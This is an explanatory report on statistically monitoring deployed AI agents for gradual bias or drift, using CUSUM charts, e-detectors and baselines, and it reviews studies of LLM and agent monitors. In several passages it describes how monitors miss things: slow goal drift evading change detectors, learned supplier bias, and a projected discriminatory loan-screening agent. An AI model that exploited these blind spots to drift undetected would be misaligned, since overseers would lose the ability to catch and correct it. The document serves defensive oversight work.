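The simulation is simple. All the agents used the same model, looked up stored answers and could talk to every other agent. The chart followed the group as a whole, so it couldn't identify which agent had changed. The researchers also calculated each step's number from the complete record, including later steps. A live monitor would have to fix the scale in advance using a reference period, which brings back the problem of choosing that period.

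For the purchasing agent, the more important limitation is that the monitor had access only to questions and answers. Helm and colleagues expect the same tradeoff for monitors that can read an agent's reasoning, tool calls and memory, but they leave this open. Access to the agent's notes might ease the tradeoff. If the notes contain a new entry about faster deliveries, a reviewer can check it against the supplier's delivery records. If the entry is true, the judge can account for the faster deliveries when scoring orders, and the agent's average score should stay at zero even as the supplier's share of orders rises. The buyer can then keep a fixed baseline of zero without penalizing the agent for learning.

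This moves the difficulty to the judge, who has to keep up with everything the agent learns and check whether it is true. It works well for delivery times and prices, but less well for something like the agent's growing sense that a supplier is "reliable", which could be a sound lesson from experience or the beginning of a bias.

### Keeping track of an agent that learns

To separate the two, the buyer can test the agent at regular intervals on a fixed set of sample orders whose right answers shouldn't change. In the simulation by Helm and colleagues, the 40 questions with permanent answers could have served this purpose, since agents with either kind of memory answered nearly all of them correctly while their answers to the other ten kept changing. The buyer should test a copy of the agent that includes its current notes, then discard the copy so that the test doesn't become part of the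 agent's memory.

*PRISM* (2026), a tool for maintaining company chatbots, reruns all its tests on the deployed chatbot every day. If a test that used to pass fails, the tool treats this as drift and writes a revised prompt for a person to review. The buyer would have to add up results across days to find a lean as small as the purchasing agent's. With 100 close calls a day, a yes-or-no CUSUM would take about eight days to detect a move from 50% to 54%.

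An agent repaired until it passes a fixed set of tests may still show the same bias on orders unlike those in the tests. *RADE* therefore recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one. The permanent set makes results comparable over time, and the fresh set shows whether they still hold for current work.

A second remedy is to let the baseline change only when someone approves it, and to record the date, the reason and the evidence. NIST advises laboratories to first look for drift and repair or recalibrate their equipment, and to set a new baseline from recent data only if they can't bring the process back into control. The same rule would stop the buyer from accepting a new baseline just because the old one kept causing alarms.

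A new model from the provider is the clearest reason to reset the baseline. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent at once, discarding its old baseline and recent records, and letting it return only after it has passed a new validation and has a new baseline. Otherwise, the monitor would compare the new model with the old one's behaviour, which could cause false alarms or false reassurance. The new model may also be biased from the start, so the validation needs to include a test against an outside standard. The old records are still worth keeping, because they are the only way to measure how far the agent's behaviour has shifted over several updates.

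The FDA has a procedure for reviewing such changes to medical devices in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks the maker of an AI-enabled device to describe the modifications it plans, how it will test them and what effects they might have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without a new application for each one.

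Even careful approvals can add up to a large decline. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*, when each new treatment is shown to be not much worse than the last, but after several rounds the latest is much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. They measured the share of ill patients the software correctly identified and the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared. An update could pass if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other.

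In one simulation, each proposed update worsened one measure by 2.5 points and improved the other by 1.25, alternating which one worsened. In another, the updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The two measures ended up almost equal, so the table gives one figure for both.

| Each update had to pass a comparison with | Final accuracy, gradual decline (79% at the start) | Final accuracy, improvement then ups and downs (70% at the start) |
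|---|---|---|
| The latest approved version | 72% | 80% |
| The original version | 78% | 75% |
| Every approved version | 78% | 80% |

Comparing each update only with the latest version allowed the gradual decline, even though every approved update had passed a test. Comparing only with the original prevented that, but once the software had improved, the original was too easy to beat, and the policy approved many updates that made the software worse. Comparing with every approved version avoided both problems. Feng and colleagues also adjusted that policy's error rate for the number of tests, so the extra comparisons may not account for all of its advantage.

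The strict policy was slower to adopt real improvements. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current version, its accuracy averaged about 75% over the whole period, compared with 77% for the policy that checked only the latest version. The strict policy also depended on stable conditions. In a simulation where the ranking of the versions kept changing, it ended at 63%, while the original version would have scored 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes the same weakness in earlier safeguards of this kind, whose guarantees hold only if the data don't shift over time. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

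For the purchasing agent, the equivalent safeguard is a limit on total movement from the original reference. Suppose the buyer approves a new baseline each month as long as it is within 0.05σ of the last one. After two years, the approved baseline could be 1.2σ from the original reference. A second rule could require a full investigation before any baseline moves more than 0.1σ from that reference, which would stop this after two months of movement in the same direction. If the investigation finds that the agent has learned something useful, the buyer can set a new reference and record why.

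A limit like this keeps the agent close to its original behavior, including any bias it started with, so the buyer has to test the original agent before relying on it. If the two runs in each name swap have a correlation of 0.5, about 270 pairs are enough to detect a lean of 0.1σ with 5% error rates. The buyer can run these pairs before the agent places its first real order.

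## How can false alarms be controlled when actions are dependent and normal behaviour is uncertain?

The purchasing agent's chart averages one false alarm per 10,000 orders, but only if the noise in each order is independent and the buyer knows exactly where an unbiased agent's scores would centre. In practice, neither condition usually holds. An agent may place dozens of orders after reading the same notes and price list, and the buyer often has to estimate normal behaviour from a limited record. Even a chart that works as designed can raise too many alarms when a company runs thousands of agents.

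### When errors come in clusters

Suppose the error in each order has a correlation of 0.5 with the error in the next order, 0.25 with the one after that, and so on, halving each time. Errors then cancel more slowly, and the variance of a long average is larger than it would be for independent orders by a factor of

1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3.

A much weaker correlation can produce a larger factor if many orders share it. If the agent places 50 orders per run and any two orders in a run have a correlation of 0.1, the formula used for orders in a session gives a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9.

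The table shows the effect on the chart with k = 0.05 and h = 38.9. The last column gives the detection delay for the 0.1σ lean after the buyer has adjusted the chart to bring false alarms back to one per 10,000 orders.

| Errors | Variance of a long average | Orders per false alarm, original limit | Delay after resetting the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1× | 10,000 | 605 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between neighbours | 3× | about 900 | 1,250 |
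| Runs of 50, correlation of 0.1 within a run | 5.9× | roughly 600 | 1,850 |

A buyer who ignored the dependence would get a false alarm at least once a week instead of once every ten weeks, and might reasonably conclude that the chart was useless.

Johnson and Bagshaw studied this problem in 1974, and *Modified Mixed Exponentially Weighted Moving Average-Cumulative Sum Control Charts for Autocorrelated Process* quotes their conclusion that the CUSUM "is not robust" when its assumptions fail. They proposed a correction to the average run length for the simplest kind of dependence, in which each observation depends directly only on the one before. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) gives design tables for the same kind of dependence with independent noise added to each observation. This seems closer to an agent whose working notes change slowly while its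 individual choices vary.

Collecting data faster makes the dependence worse. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* that observations become correlated when they arrive faster than a disturbance dies away. For example, if a price list is out of date for a day, an agent that places one order that day makes one mistake, while an agent that places 500 makes hundreds of related mistakes.

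### Three ways to set the limit

The simplest remedy is again to chart the average score of each run. With 50 orders per run and a correlation of 0.1, a run's average has a standard deviation of 0.34σ, so a lean of 0.1σ is 0.29 of that standard deviation. A CUSUM tuned to that shift takes about 37 runs to detect it, or the 1,850 orders in the table. The buyer doesn't have to know how the errors within a run are related, only that different runs are roughly independent. However, even a large shift can't trigger an alarm until the run ends.

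A second remedy is to model the dependence and chart the residuals, which are the model's prediction errors. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best prediction for the next score is half the current one, measured from the baseline. The residuals are independent if the model is right. But they average 0.1σ at the first leaning order and only 0.05σ from the second on, because the predictions then include half of the lean. Larsen and colleagues describe how a chart that tests each residual separately is most likely to catch the shift at the first observation and less likely to afterwards. A CUSUM can still add up the smaller residuals. It takes about 1,250 orders to detect the lean, the same as charting the original scores with a higher limit, because modelling the dependence doesn't add evidence.

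The third option is to find the limit by experiment. The buyer takes a long record of normal operation, draws whole runs from it at random, strings them together into artificial histories and raises h until false alarms in those histories are rare enough. The runs are kept whole because shuffling individual orders would destroy the dependence that the buyer is trying to allow for. This method also works for scores that don't follow a bell curve. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (Chatterjee and Qiu, 2009) sets CUSUM limits by resampling for processes whose distribution in normal operation is unknown. *Monitoring autocorrelated processes using a distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart* (Lee, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2009) instead uses training data to estimate the sum of the covariances at all distances, which is the quantity that tripled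 in the first example, and sets the limit from that.

If the buyer has a model of the dependence, simulation can replace the old record. Larsen and colleagues simulated 21,512 histories for each candidate limit to estimate an average run length of 370 to within about 5 observations. For a chart with an average run length of 10,000, a few hundred histories would be enough to estimate it to within about 10%. That requires a few million simulated scores, which a laptop can produce quickly.

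None of these remedies corrects for dependence that is missing from the record. If a catalogue error affects every run for a month and the baseline covers a fortnight without such errors, the chart will still flag a lean. The flag is in a sense correct, because the agent does favour the supplier that month, but the catalogue error is the cause.

### How long a baseline has to be

A baseline is an average of noisy scores, so it has its own error. With 400 independent orders, its standard error is σ/√400 = 0.05σ, which is as large as the chart's allowance. If the baseline is 0.05σ too low, every new score looks 0.05σ too high, and the allowance only offsets this error. The unbiased agent's sum then has no tendency to fall, and false alarms come every 1,600 orders. With a baseline 0.1σ too low, the unbiased agent looks exactly like the leaning one. If the baseline is instead 0.05σ too high,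 the chart takes 1,600 orders to detect the lean rather than 605.

One response is to raise the limit until the chart is probably safe despite the error. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) does this by resampling the baseline data to see how much the estimate could have varied. It argues that a guarantee for the particular chart in use is generally more relevant than good average performance across all the baselines someone might have collected, because people usually run a chart for some time without re-estimating the baseline. The table applies the idea to the purchasing agent using a simpler calculation that treats the baseline's error as normally distributed. The last two columns show the limit that gives a 90% chance of at least 10,000 orders per false alarm, and the delay with that limit when the baseline is accurate.

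| Orders in the baseline | Standard error | Orders per false alarm if the baseline is one standard error too low | Limit for a 90% guarantee | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.05σ | 1,600 | 175 | 3,300 |
| 2,500 | 0.02σ | 4,300 | 55 | 930 |
| 10,000 | 0.01σ | 6,400 | 45 | 735 |
| 40,000 | 0.005σ | 8,000 | 42 | 665 |

Ten weeks of baseline orders therefore seems a sensible minimum for a lean this small, and a baseline of less than three weeks already makes monitoring noticeably worse. Dependence between orders further increases the number needed. With runs of 50 and a correlation of 0.1, the buyer needs 5.9 times as many orders for the same precision, so the 10,000 in the table become 59,000, or more than a year of purchases. The agent's model or instructions will probably have changed by then.

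An error in the estimated spread, σ, matters less. An estimate from 400 orders is typically off by about 3.5%, and underestimating σ by that much shortens the average time to a false alarm from 10,000 orders to about 8,000.

Name-swap tests largely avoid the problem of estimating a baseline, because theirs is zero by construction.

### Thousands of charts

At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 actions, the purchasing agent would produce about one every ten weeks. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would produce one a day, and 1,000 such agents would produce 1,000 a day.

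Expected numbers of false alarms add up across charts even when the charts depend on each other, so a company can divide the total it will tolerate by the number of charts. For one agent with 10,000 actions a day, allowing one false alarm a year means raising the limit from 38.9 to about 97, which increases the detection delay from 605 actions to about 1,760. Allowing one false alarm a year across the whole fleet raises each agent's limit to about 166 and the delay to about 3,100 actions, which is less than eight hours of work. A purchasing agent with 1,000 orders a week would take about three weeks to place that many.

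Such strict limits are very sensitive to errors in the baseline. If every agent's baseline were 0.01σ too low, the fleet would have about 18 false alarms a year instead of one. On a single chart with the original limit, the same error would only shorten the gap between false alarms from 10,000 actions to 6,400.

Accepting some false alarms may also be better than trying to avoid nearly all of them. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) distinguishes the chance that at least one reported change is false, the expected number of false reports, and the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of reports that are false. Suppose a company watches 1,000 purchasing agents, each placing 1,000 orders a week, and lets each chart average one false alarm per 100,000 orders. It should expect about ten false alarms a week. If 40 charts raise an alarm in one week,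 roughly 30 of them are probably real, and a team that can investigate 40 agents may find that acceptable.

In a week when no agent has changed, though, all ten alarms are false. A method that guarantees a low false discovery rate at every moment must therefore make any false alarm unlikely, however long it runs. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), such methods raise their thresholds over time, so they can be very slow to detect a late change. The survey describes a compromise called *error over patience*, which weighs errors against how long the monitor has been running.

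The number of alarms can also overstate the number of problems. If all 1,000 agents read the same faulty catalogue, hundreds of charts may cross their limits together because of that one fault.

### Betting against the agent

The limits described so far require a model of the noise or a good record of it. A newer family of methods requires neither and also lets the buyer check the results as often as they like.

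Repeating an ordinary significance test raises the chance of a false alarm. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to the glide library's monitoring tools, gives the chance of at least one false alarm in t independent checks as 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, where α is the false-alarm rate of each check. By this formula, a buyer who tests each week's orders at the 5% level has a 93% chance of a false alarm within a year.

The alternative is to treat the test as a series of bets with play money. The buyer starts with a pot of 1 and, before each order, bets part of it, say 8%, that the order will favour the supplier. The pot is multiplied by 1.08 if the order does and by 0.92 if it doesn't. An unbiased agent favours the supplier 50% of the time, so the average multiplier is 1. The bet is then fair, and the expected size of the pot stays at 1 however many orders are placed.

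By Markov's inequality, a pot that can't go below zero and averages 1 has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more at any fixed time, because a higher chance would push its average above 1. *Ville's inequality* extends this to every time at once. If nothing is wrong, the chance that the pot *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the buyer stops betting as soon as the pot reaches 20. Stopping early can't make a fair game profitable, so the pot still averages 1, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The buyer can therefore check the pot after every order, forever, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

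The leaning agent favours the supplier in 54% of orders, so the logarithm of the pot grows on average by

0.54 × ln 1.08 + 0.46 × ln 0.92 ≈ 0.0032 per order.

Reaching 20 means gaining ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 950 orders.

The size of the bet affects how quickly the bias is detected but not the guarantee against false alarms. For this lean, a bet of 8% grows the pot fastest, and its two multipliers are the likelihood ratios from Wald's test. A bet of 4% grows the pot three-quarters as fast. At 16% the pot no longer grows, and with larger bets it shrinks even though the agent is biased. Since nobody knows the lean in advance, the buyer can split the pot among many bet sizes and add up the results. The total is still fair, and the best-sized bets eventually make up most of it.

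### From one pot to a change detector

A single pot works badly if the agent becomes biased later. While the agent is unbiased, the pot's average size stays at 1, but only because the pot grows large in a few lucky histories. A typical pot loses about 0.3% per order and falls to 0.0016 after 2,000 orders. If the bias starts then, the pot takes about 2,000 more orders just to recover its losses.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by adding a fresh unit of money before every order. Each new unit starts its own series of bets, so one of them always starts just as the lean does. The buyer doesn't have to track the units separately. If M is the total and L is the latest multiplier,

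new M = L × (previous M + 1), with an alarm when M reaches 1/α.

This short run uses exaggerated settings. The bet is half the pot, so each multiplier is 1.5 or 0.5, and the alarm limit is 20. The agent starts to favour the supplier after the sixth order.

| Order | Favours the supplier? | Pot from the first unit only | Total of all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.75 | 2.25 |
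| 3 | No | 0.38 | 1.63 |
| 4 | No | 0.19 | 1.31 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.28 | 3.47 |
| 6 | No | 0.14 | 2.23 |
| 7 | Yes | 0.21 | 4.85 |
| 8 | Yes | 0.32 | 8.78 |
| 9 | No | 0.16 | 4.89 |
| 10 | Yes | 0.24 | 8.83 |
| 11 | Yes | 0.36 | 14.75 |
| 12 | Yes | 0.53 | 23.62 |

The total crosses 20 at the twelfth order, while the first unit has still not recovered its early losses.

The guarantee has a short proof. If nothing is wrong, the bets make no money on average, so the expected total when the buyer stops is at most the expected amount paid in, which is one unit per order. The total at an alarm is at least 1/α, so the average number of orders before a false alarm must also be at least 1/α. Shin and colleagues call any process with this property an *e-detector*. The guarantee is weaker than Ville's because it makes false alarms rare but doesn't cap the chance of ever having one. Shin and colleagues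 note that the stronger guarantee is possible, but only with a detection delay that keeps growing the later the change comes.

Their version for general scores works in the same way. If every score lies between 0 and 1 and the normal average is at most m, the multiplier for a score x is 1 + λ(x/m − 1), where λ is the size of the bet. They tried it on the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that improved sharply after LeBron James returned for the 2014–15 season. They assumed only that no margin exceeds 80 points and that the average was −1 or lower before the change. With a limit that guarantees at least 1,000 games per false alarm, more than twelve regular seasons, the e-detector raised its alarm in March 2015. With the same limit, a version that kept only the largest pot, as a CUSUM does, raised its alarm in February 2016.

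### What the guarantee costs and assumes

For the purchasing agent, the added delay is small. The table compares monitors of the agent's yes-or-no record, with 8% bets and under ideal conditions. The last column assumes no false alarm before the lean starts.

| Monitor | Promise about false alarms | Delay, lean from the first order | Delay, lean after 10,000 unbiased orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with an exact limit | One per 10,000 orders, if the noise model is right | 820 | 690 |
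| E-detector, total of all pots | At most one per 10,000 orders on average | 950 | 660 |
| E-detector, largest pot only | At most one per 10,000 orders on average | 2,600 | 2,400 |
| Single pot | At most a 5% chance, ever | 950 | 11,000 |

Simulations by Shin and colleagues show a similar pattern for a larger shift, from 50% to 60%, with one false alarm per 500 observations. A CUSUM designed for the exact size of the shift, with an exact limit, took 91 observations in its worst case to detect it. A generalised likelihood ratio chart, which estimated the size, took 124. The e-detector was designed for any new rate between 51% and 99% and used the simple 1/α limit. It performed well overall and was faster than the CUSUM when the change came late.

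The e-detector requires a normal order to have an average score of at most m, *given everything that has already happened*. It doesn't require a bell curve, a known spread or identical conditions across orders. Shin and colleagues correctly describe their method as working without independence, but the condition on the average score still rules out much of the dependence found in agents. If one order that favours the supplier makes the next more likely to do so, the bets stop being fair. A stale price list that tilts fifty consecutive orders will make the buyer money just as a real bias would. If earlier runs don't help to predict the next, the remedy is again to bet once per run, on the run's average score.

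Uncertainty about the baseline is easier to handle, because the buyer can choose a cautious m. A yes-or-no rate estimated from 2,500 baseline orders has a standard error of one percentage point. If the buyer sets m at 51% instead of 50%, the false-alarm guarantee holds for any agent whose normal rate is 51% or lower, but the detection delay for the leaning agent rises from 950 orders to about 1,400. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) treats both normal and changed behaviour as unknown. Its monitor looks for any change from one to the other, so it would not help with a bias present from the first order.

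### Learning what to bet on

The guarantee holds for any bet placed before the next observation arrives, so the buyer can also change what they bet on. After 500 orders, the buyer might suspect that the agent favours suppliers with long product descriptions and start betting on that. Choosing the question after seeing the data would invalidate an ordinary test, but the new bet remains fair because only future orders count towards it.

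In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) use this freedom to monitor text and images. At each step, their program estimates when the data changed and trains a classifier to distinguish observations before that point from those after it. It then bets that the next observation will look like the later group. The return on the bet is the classifier's score for the new observation minus its average score on a *calibration set*, a small sample of normal data that the program never uses for training.

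That average only estimates what normal data would score, so the bets are only approximately fair. Zhou and colleagues proved that the false-alarm guarantee holds in the limit as the calibration set grows. In simulations without a change, 30 calibration examples were usually enough. The clearest failure came with only 10 examples and a target of one false alarm per 10,000 observations.

They tested several ways of representing the data. One used embeddings, lists of numbers in which similar texts or images have similar values. A second split the embeddings into a few separate features. In a third, GPT-4.1 mini generated yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentions a restaurant's atmosphere, and answered them for each observation. An ensemble averaged the first and third. They compared these methods with fixed monitors, which looked for patterns chosen in advance.

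In the first experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The question-based monitor was the fastest practical method, only slightly slower than a monitor given the true direction of the change. A fixed monitor built from a written description of the right change was surprisingly slow, which suggests that a correct description isn't enough if it translates poorly into numbers. In the second experiment, the share of photographs showing birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, and in another version the share showing white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. The ensemble was fastest in both versions, followed by the question-based monitor.

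The third experiment used clinical notes from the University of California, San Francisco, where doctors edit notes drafted by an AI tool. The tool's vendor had updated its model in February 2026 without giving details. All the adaptive monitors detected the change much faster than the fixed ones. The ensemble and the embedding monitor did best, probably because the update changed the overall structure of the notes. The questions still helped explain the change. In one run, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical material fell from 93% to 60%, and rheumatologists also reported that the new notes contained less unneeded information.

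There is less evidence on false alarms for the question-based monitor. Zhou and colleagues tested the other adaptive monitors on streams in which nothing changed, 100 of reviews and 100 for each bird experiment, and false alarms were no more common than intended. They didn't do this for the question-based version because of its cost, a median of $2.26 per stream of reviews and $13.59 per stream of notes. They argue that its guarantee follows from the same design, since the language model only chooses and measures features. That seems right as long as the model answers the questions consistently. As they acknowledge, an unannounced update to the model would break the guarantee.

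The theory also assumes independent observations, so each of an agent's runs would again have to count as one observation. These changes were also much larger than the purchasing agent's move from 50% to 54%. A calibration set of 30 yes-or-no answers has a standard error of nine percentage points, more than twice that shift. The study's fixed bet size is also too large. If the program bet directly on whether each order favours the supplier, its pots would shrink on average unless more than 56% of orders did. Smaller bets would fix this, but they would also let a small calibration error build up into a false alarm, so the buyer would still need thousands of normal orders for comparison.

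## How well have these methods worked on language models and agents?

Charts and sequential tests have worked well on language models when the change was large and the score tracked it closely. They have often failed when the score was a poor measure, the record was short or the baseline was wrong. Nobody seems to have tested them on a long-running agent whose bias is as small as the purchasing agent's, so the evidence for such agents is indirect.

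### Conversations that declined from the first turn

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports the least favourable results. Language models often become less accurate in long conversations, partly because they build on their own earlier mistakes. A company usually can't see this because it doesn't know the right answers. Şenol tested whether signals that need no answer key would give a warning, including *coherence* (whether the steps of an answer contradict each other) and *stability* (how similar a model's repeated answers to the same question are).

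In the first experiment, models solved 48 maths problems that a user revealed piece by piece. GPT-4o mini solved 43 problems when it couldn't see its own earlier replies and 33 when it could, while Mistral-7B dropped from 17 to 3. Şenol then joined finished sessions into streams that switched partway from sessions without the earlier replies to sessions with them, and ran standard change detectors on the streams. The detection thresholds allowed a false alarm in 5% of streams without a switch. The best combination of signal and detector caught 6.7% of the switches, barely more than false alarms alone would.

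The poor results seem to come mostly from the choice of signals. Coherence and stability rose in these streams while accuracy fell. A model that has reached a wrong total can reason from it coherently and make the same mistake every time, so more data won't help if the chart only flags drops in coherence or stability.

The second experiment used 100-turn conversations in which a model had to keep track of something like a budget or a warehouse's stock, with one exact answer per turn. In some conversations the questions became harder or easier at a planned turn, and the detectors had 33 turns to flag the change. Conversations of constant difficulty served as the baseline for normal behaviour, but accuracy fell in all of them, from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Because the baseline was itself getting worse, in most configurations no threshold on accuracy could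 keep false alarms to 5%. The other signals caught at most 11% of the planned changes. A purchasing agent that has been biased since its first order causes a similar problem, because a baseline built from its past orders would already contain the bias.

Şenol removed this decline by giving the models a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation so far. Detection rules tuned on GPT-4o mini still failed on Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, so the declining baseline can't explain that failure. One likely cause is that the monitor averaged over 20 turns at a time and discarded its first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34.

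After seeing these results, Şenol tried a CUSUM that compared each turn with a fixed baseline from the first 30 turns. The table shows how many of the 18 conversations with a planned change each chart detected.

| Model | Original CUSUM on accuracy | Fixed-baseline CUSUM on accuracy | Fixed-baseline CUSUM on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | used for tuning | 13 | 5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 6 | 14 | 5 |
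| Gemma 3 12B | 1 | 15 | 8 |

The new accuracy chart was much better, but its thresholds also came from GPT-4o mini, and on Llama it raised false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged conversations. It requires the answer key. Tracking coherence doesn't require the key, but it missed most of the changes and usually raised the alarm later than tracking accuracy did.

Even with a good score, 100 turns give too little data to detect small changes. Şenol calculates that a single check on the average of 20 answers, with 5% false alarms and 80% power, can detect a fall from 80% accuracy only if it is at least 24 percentage points. In simulations of the detectors, which check repeatedly, the fall had to be about 50 points, while the planned changes were 10 to 30 points. Pooling six conversations reduced the detectable fall to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. By the single-check formula, detecting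 the purchasing agent's move from 50% to 54% would take about 960 yes-or-no outcomes, or nearly ten 100-turn conversations.

These models are far less capable than current frontier models. Şenol also tried the stronger Gemma 4 31B, but it answered even the hardest questions too accurately for the test to be useful.

### Sudden faults in an agent's run

CUSUMs have done better at detecting agents that suddenly break down. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) monitors three channels: the text an agent produces, how uncertain it is about each word, and details of its actions, such as the tool used and the time taken. For each channel, a small network trained only on healthy runs predicts the next step, and a CUSUM adds up the squared prediction errors that are larger than normal. An alarm goes off when the highest of the three sums crosses a limit. Dubey set the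 limit so that about 5% of healthy runs would cross it.

The data came from 2,823 runs of agents built on small Qwen and Llama models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey inserted faults at known steps, and in a set of example runs the alarm came one step after the fault. Detection varied greatly across nine collections of runs with real tools:

| Inserted fault | Faulty runs detected |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
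| Tool errors that set off more errors | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five collections |
| Malformed data | 5–50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

The goal changed suddenly, unlike in gradual value drift. Dubey reports that slow goal drift evaded every monitor of this kind. Because the network predicts each step from the ones before it, an agent that drifts slowly enough still acts roughly as predicted, much as it would stay close to a moving baseline.

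Squaring the errors also makes a small bias harder to detect, because it discards their direction. If a buyer squared the purchasing agent's scores before adding them up, the 0.1σ bias would raise the average squared score by only 1%. A test with 5% error rates would then need about 220,000 orders instead of 1,100.

The false-alarm rate also depended on the agent being monitored. After calibration on a Qwen agent, the monitor raised false alarms in 75% of a Llama agent's healthy runs, but it worked well once Dubey recalibrated it on that agent. On AFTraj-2K, a set of runs collected by other researchers, it detected only 4.8% of failures when allowed a 5% false-alarm rate. Most of those failures ended within three steps of starting, which gives a CUSUM few steps over which to accumulate evidence. In Dubey's own data, the monitor's advantage over a simpler one without memory was 9 percentage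 points in runs that lasted at most three steps after the fault and 40 points in runs that lasted nine or more.

Checks designed for the task did better still. On one set of runs, the monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs. A program that recalculated each total from the tool results caught 60% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share of failures caught to 96%, and the two checks together caught 93% in a later test on new tasks. A buyer should use such checks where an answer can be recalculated, but they don't help when two suppliers are tied, because there is no single correct answer to recalculate.

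Two other tests also involved fairly obvious drift. The monitor in *Recursive Governance* flagged all seven drifted agents in a simulation and none of the ten normal ones, but the drifted agents were 3.3 to 8.3 times over its threshold. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) uses a language model to look for departures from an agent's assigned role or goal. With either of the two larger models tested, it flagged at most 4.2% of harmless runs, and its F1 score, which is lowered by both missed cases and wrong flags, was above 93% on every benchmark.

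### When a single threshold is enough

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared a simple threshold with sequential tests that accumulate evidence by betting. The threshold monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below the threshold, as a Shewhart chart does. They used labelled examples to set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate between 5% and 50%.

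The monitors were tested on step-by-step maths solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% of the problems right, and Mistral-7B, which got 26% right. A separate model scored each step. The sequential tests found somewhat more of the wrong solutions than the threshold monitors, but much later; the threshold monitors typically raised the alarm about halfway through. On harmful text, threshold monitoring found more cases in one dataset and a sequential test found more in the other, but threshold monitoring was faster in both. All the monitors kept close to their chosen false-alarm rates, except that one sequential test exceeded its limit on Mistral at the two strictest settings.

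This fits control chart theory, because one badly wrong step is a large error and a solution has few steps over which to accumulate evidence. The choice of score mattered more than the choice of test. When Schirmer and colleagues allowed false alarms on 30% of correct solutions, the monitors caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions using the separate model's scores, but only about half using Mistral's own confidence in its words.

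*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* reaches a similar conclusion about made-up statements. The study compared detectors on 2,700 generated texts, at a rate of one false alarm per 100 tokens. A simple detector that judged each token separately took an average of 31 tokens to detect a made-up passage. A better score, still without memory, cut this to 18, and a network that also accumulated evidence cut it to between 11 and 13. Accumulation accounted for about a quarter of the improvement.

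Those delays leave out the passages that a detector missed, and every detector missed more than two-thirds. Counting the misses raises the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. The false-alarm rate is also high for practical use, because a typical text of about 120 tokens would trigger about one alarm even if it had no errors.

### A projected bias in loan decisions

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, work through a case that looks more like the purchasing agent's. An AI agent screens 500 loan applications, 12% of them from a minority group. At first it rejects 12% of applicants in both groups, but its rejection rate for the minority group then climbs steadily to 38%. A rule that tracks the gap between the groups intervenes at application 300, when the gap is 15.6 percentage points. An ordinary significance test wouldn't find a difference until about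 application 408.

This is a projection, and no agent screened any loans. Marín and Chaudhary assumed that the gap would grow linearly and calculated when each method would react. They say they did not measure detection or false-alarm rates. Because the projected gap contains no noise, lowering the rule's limit would appear to give an earlier warning without causing more false alarms.

The comparison also favours the rule because it uses the true current gap, while the significance test has to use average rejection rates since the first application, including the early period when the groups were treated almost equally. By application 300, only about 36 applicants would have come from the minority group, and the test's p-value was 0.152, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. A real monitor would have to estimate the current gap. An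 estimate from the latest 100 applications would include about 12 minority applicants and have a standard error of about 13 points, nearly as large as the gap.

A CUSUM would also give early, unbiased decisions less weight, but its false-alarm rate would be known. As in Kaplan's experiment, a broad score would hide the problem here. Marín and Chaudhary combine fairness with two other measures in a single index of the agent's health. At application 300, the trend in this index suggested that trouble was about 1,200 applications away, but the fairness limit was only 181 away.

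### Comparing a model with its earlier version

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the earlier sequential tests on language models. The test checks whether a model's behaviour has changed since an earlier version by giving both versions the same prompts and scoring their answers. A small neural network then learns to bet on differences between the scores.

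Richter and colleagues took three open models, removed their safety training in stages, and scored the answers for toxicity. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of changes even for the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original, and it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. In a separate experiment on translation, about 100 prompts were nearly always enough to tell Llama 3 from a much better translator. An auditor can set a tolerance so that the test ignores differences too small to matter.

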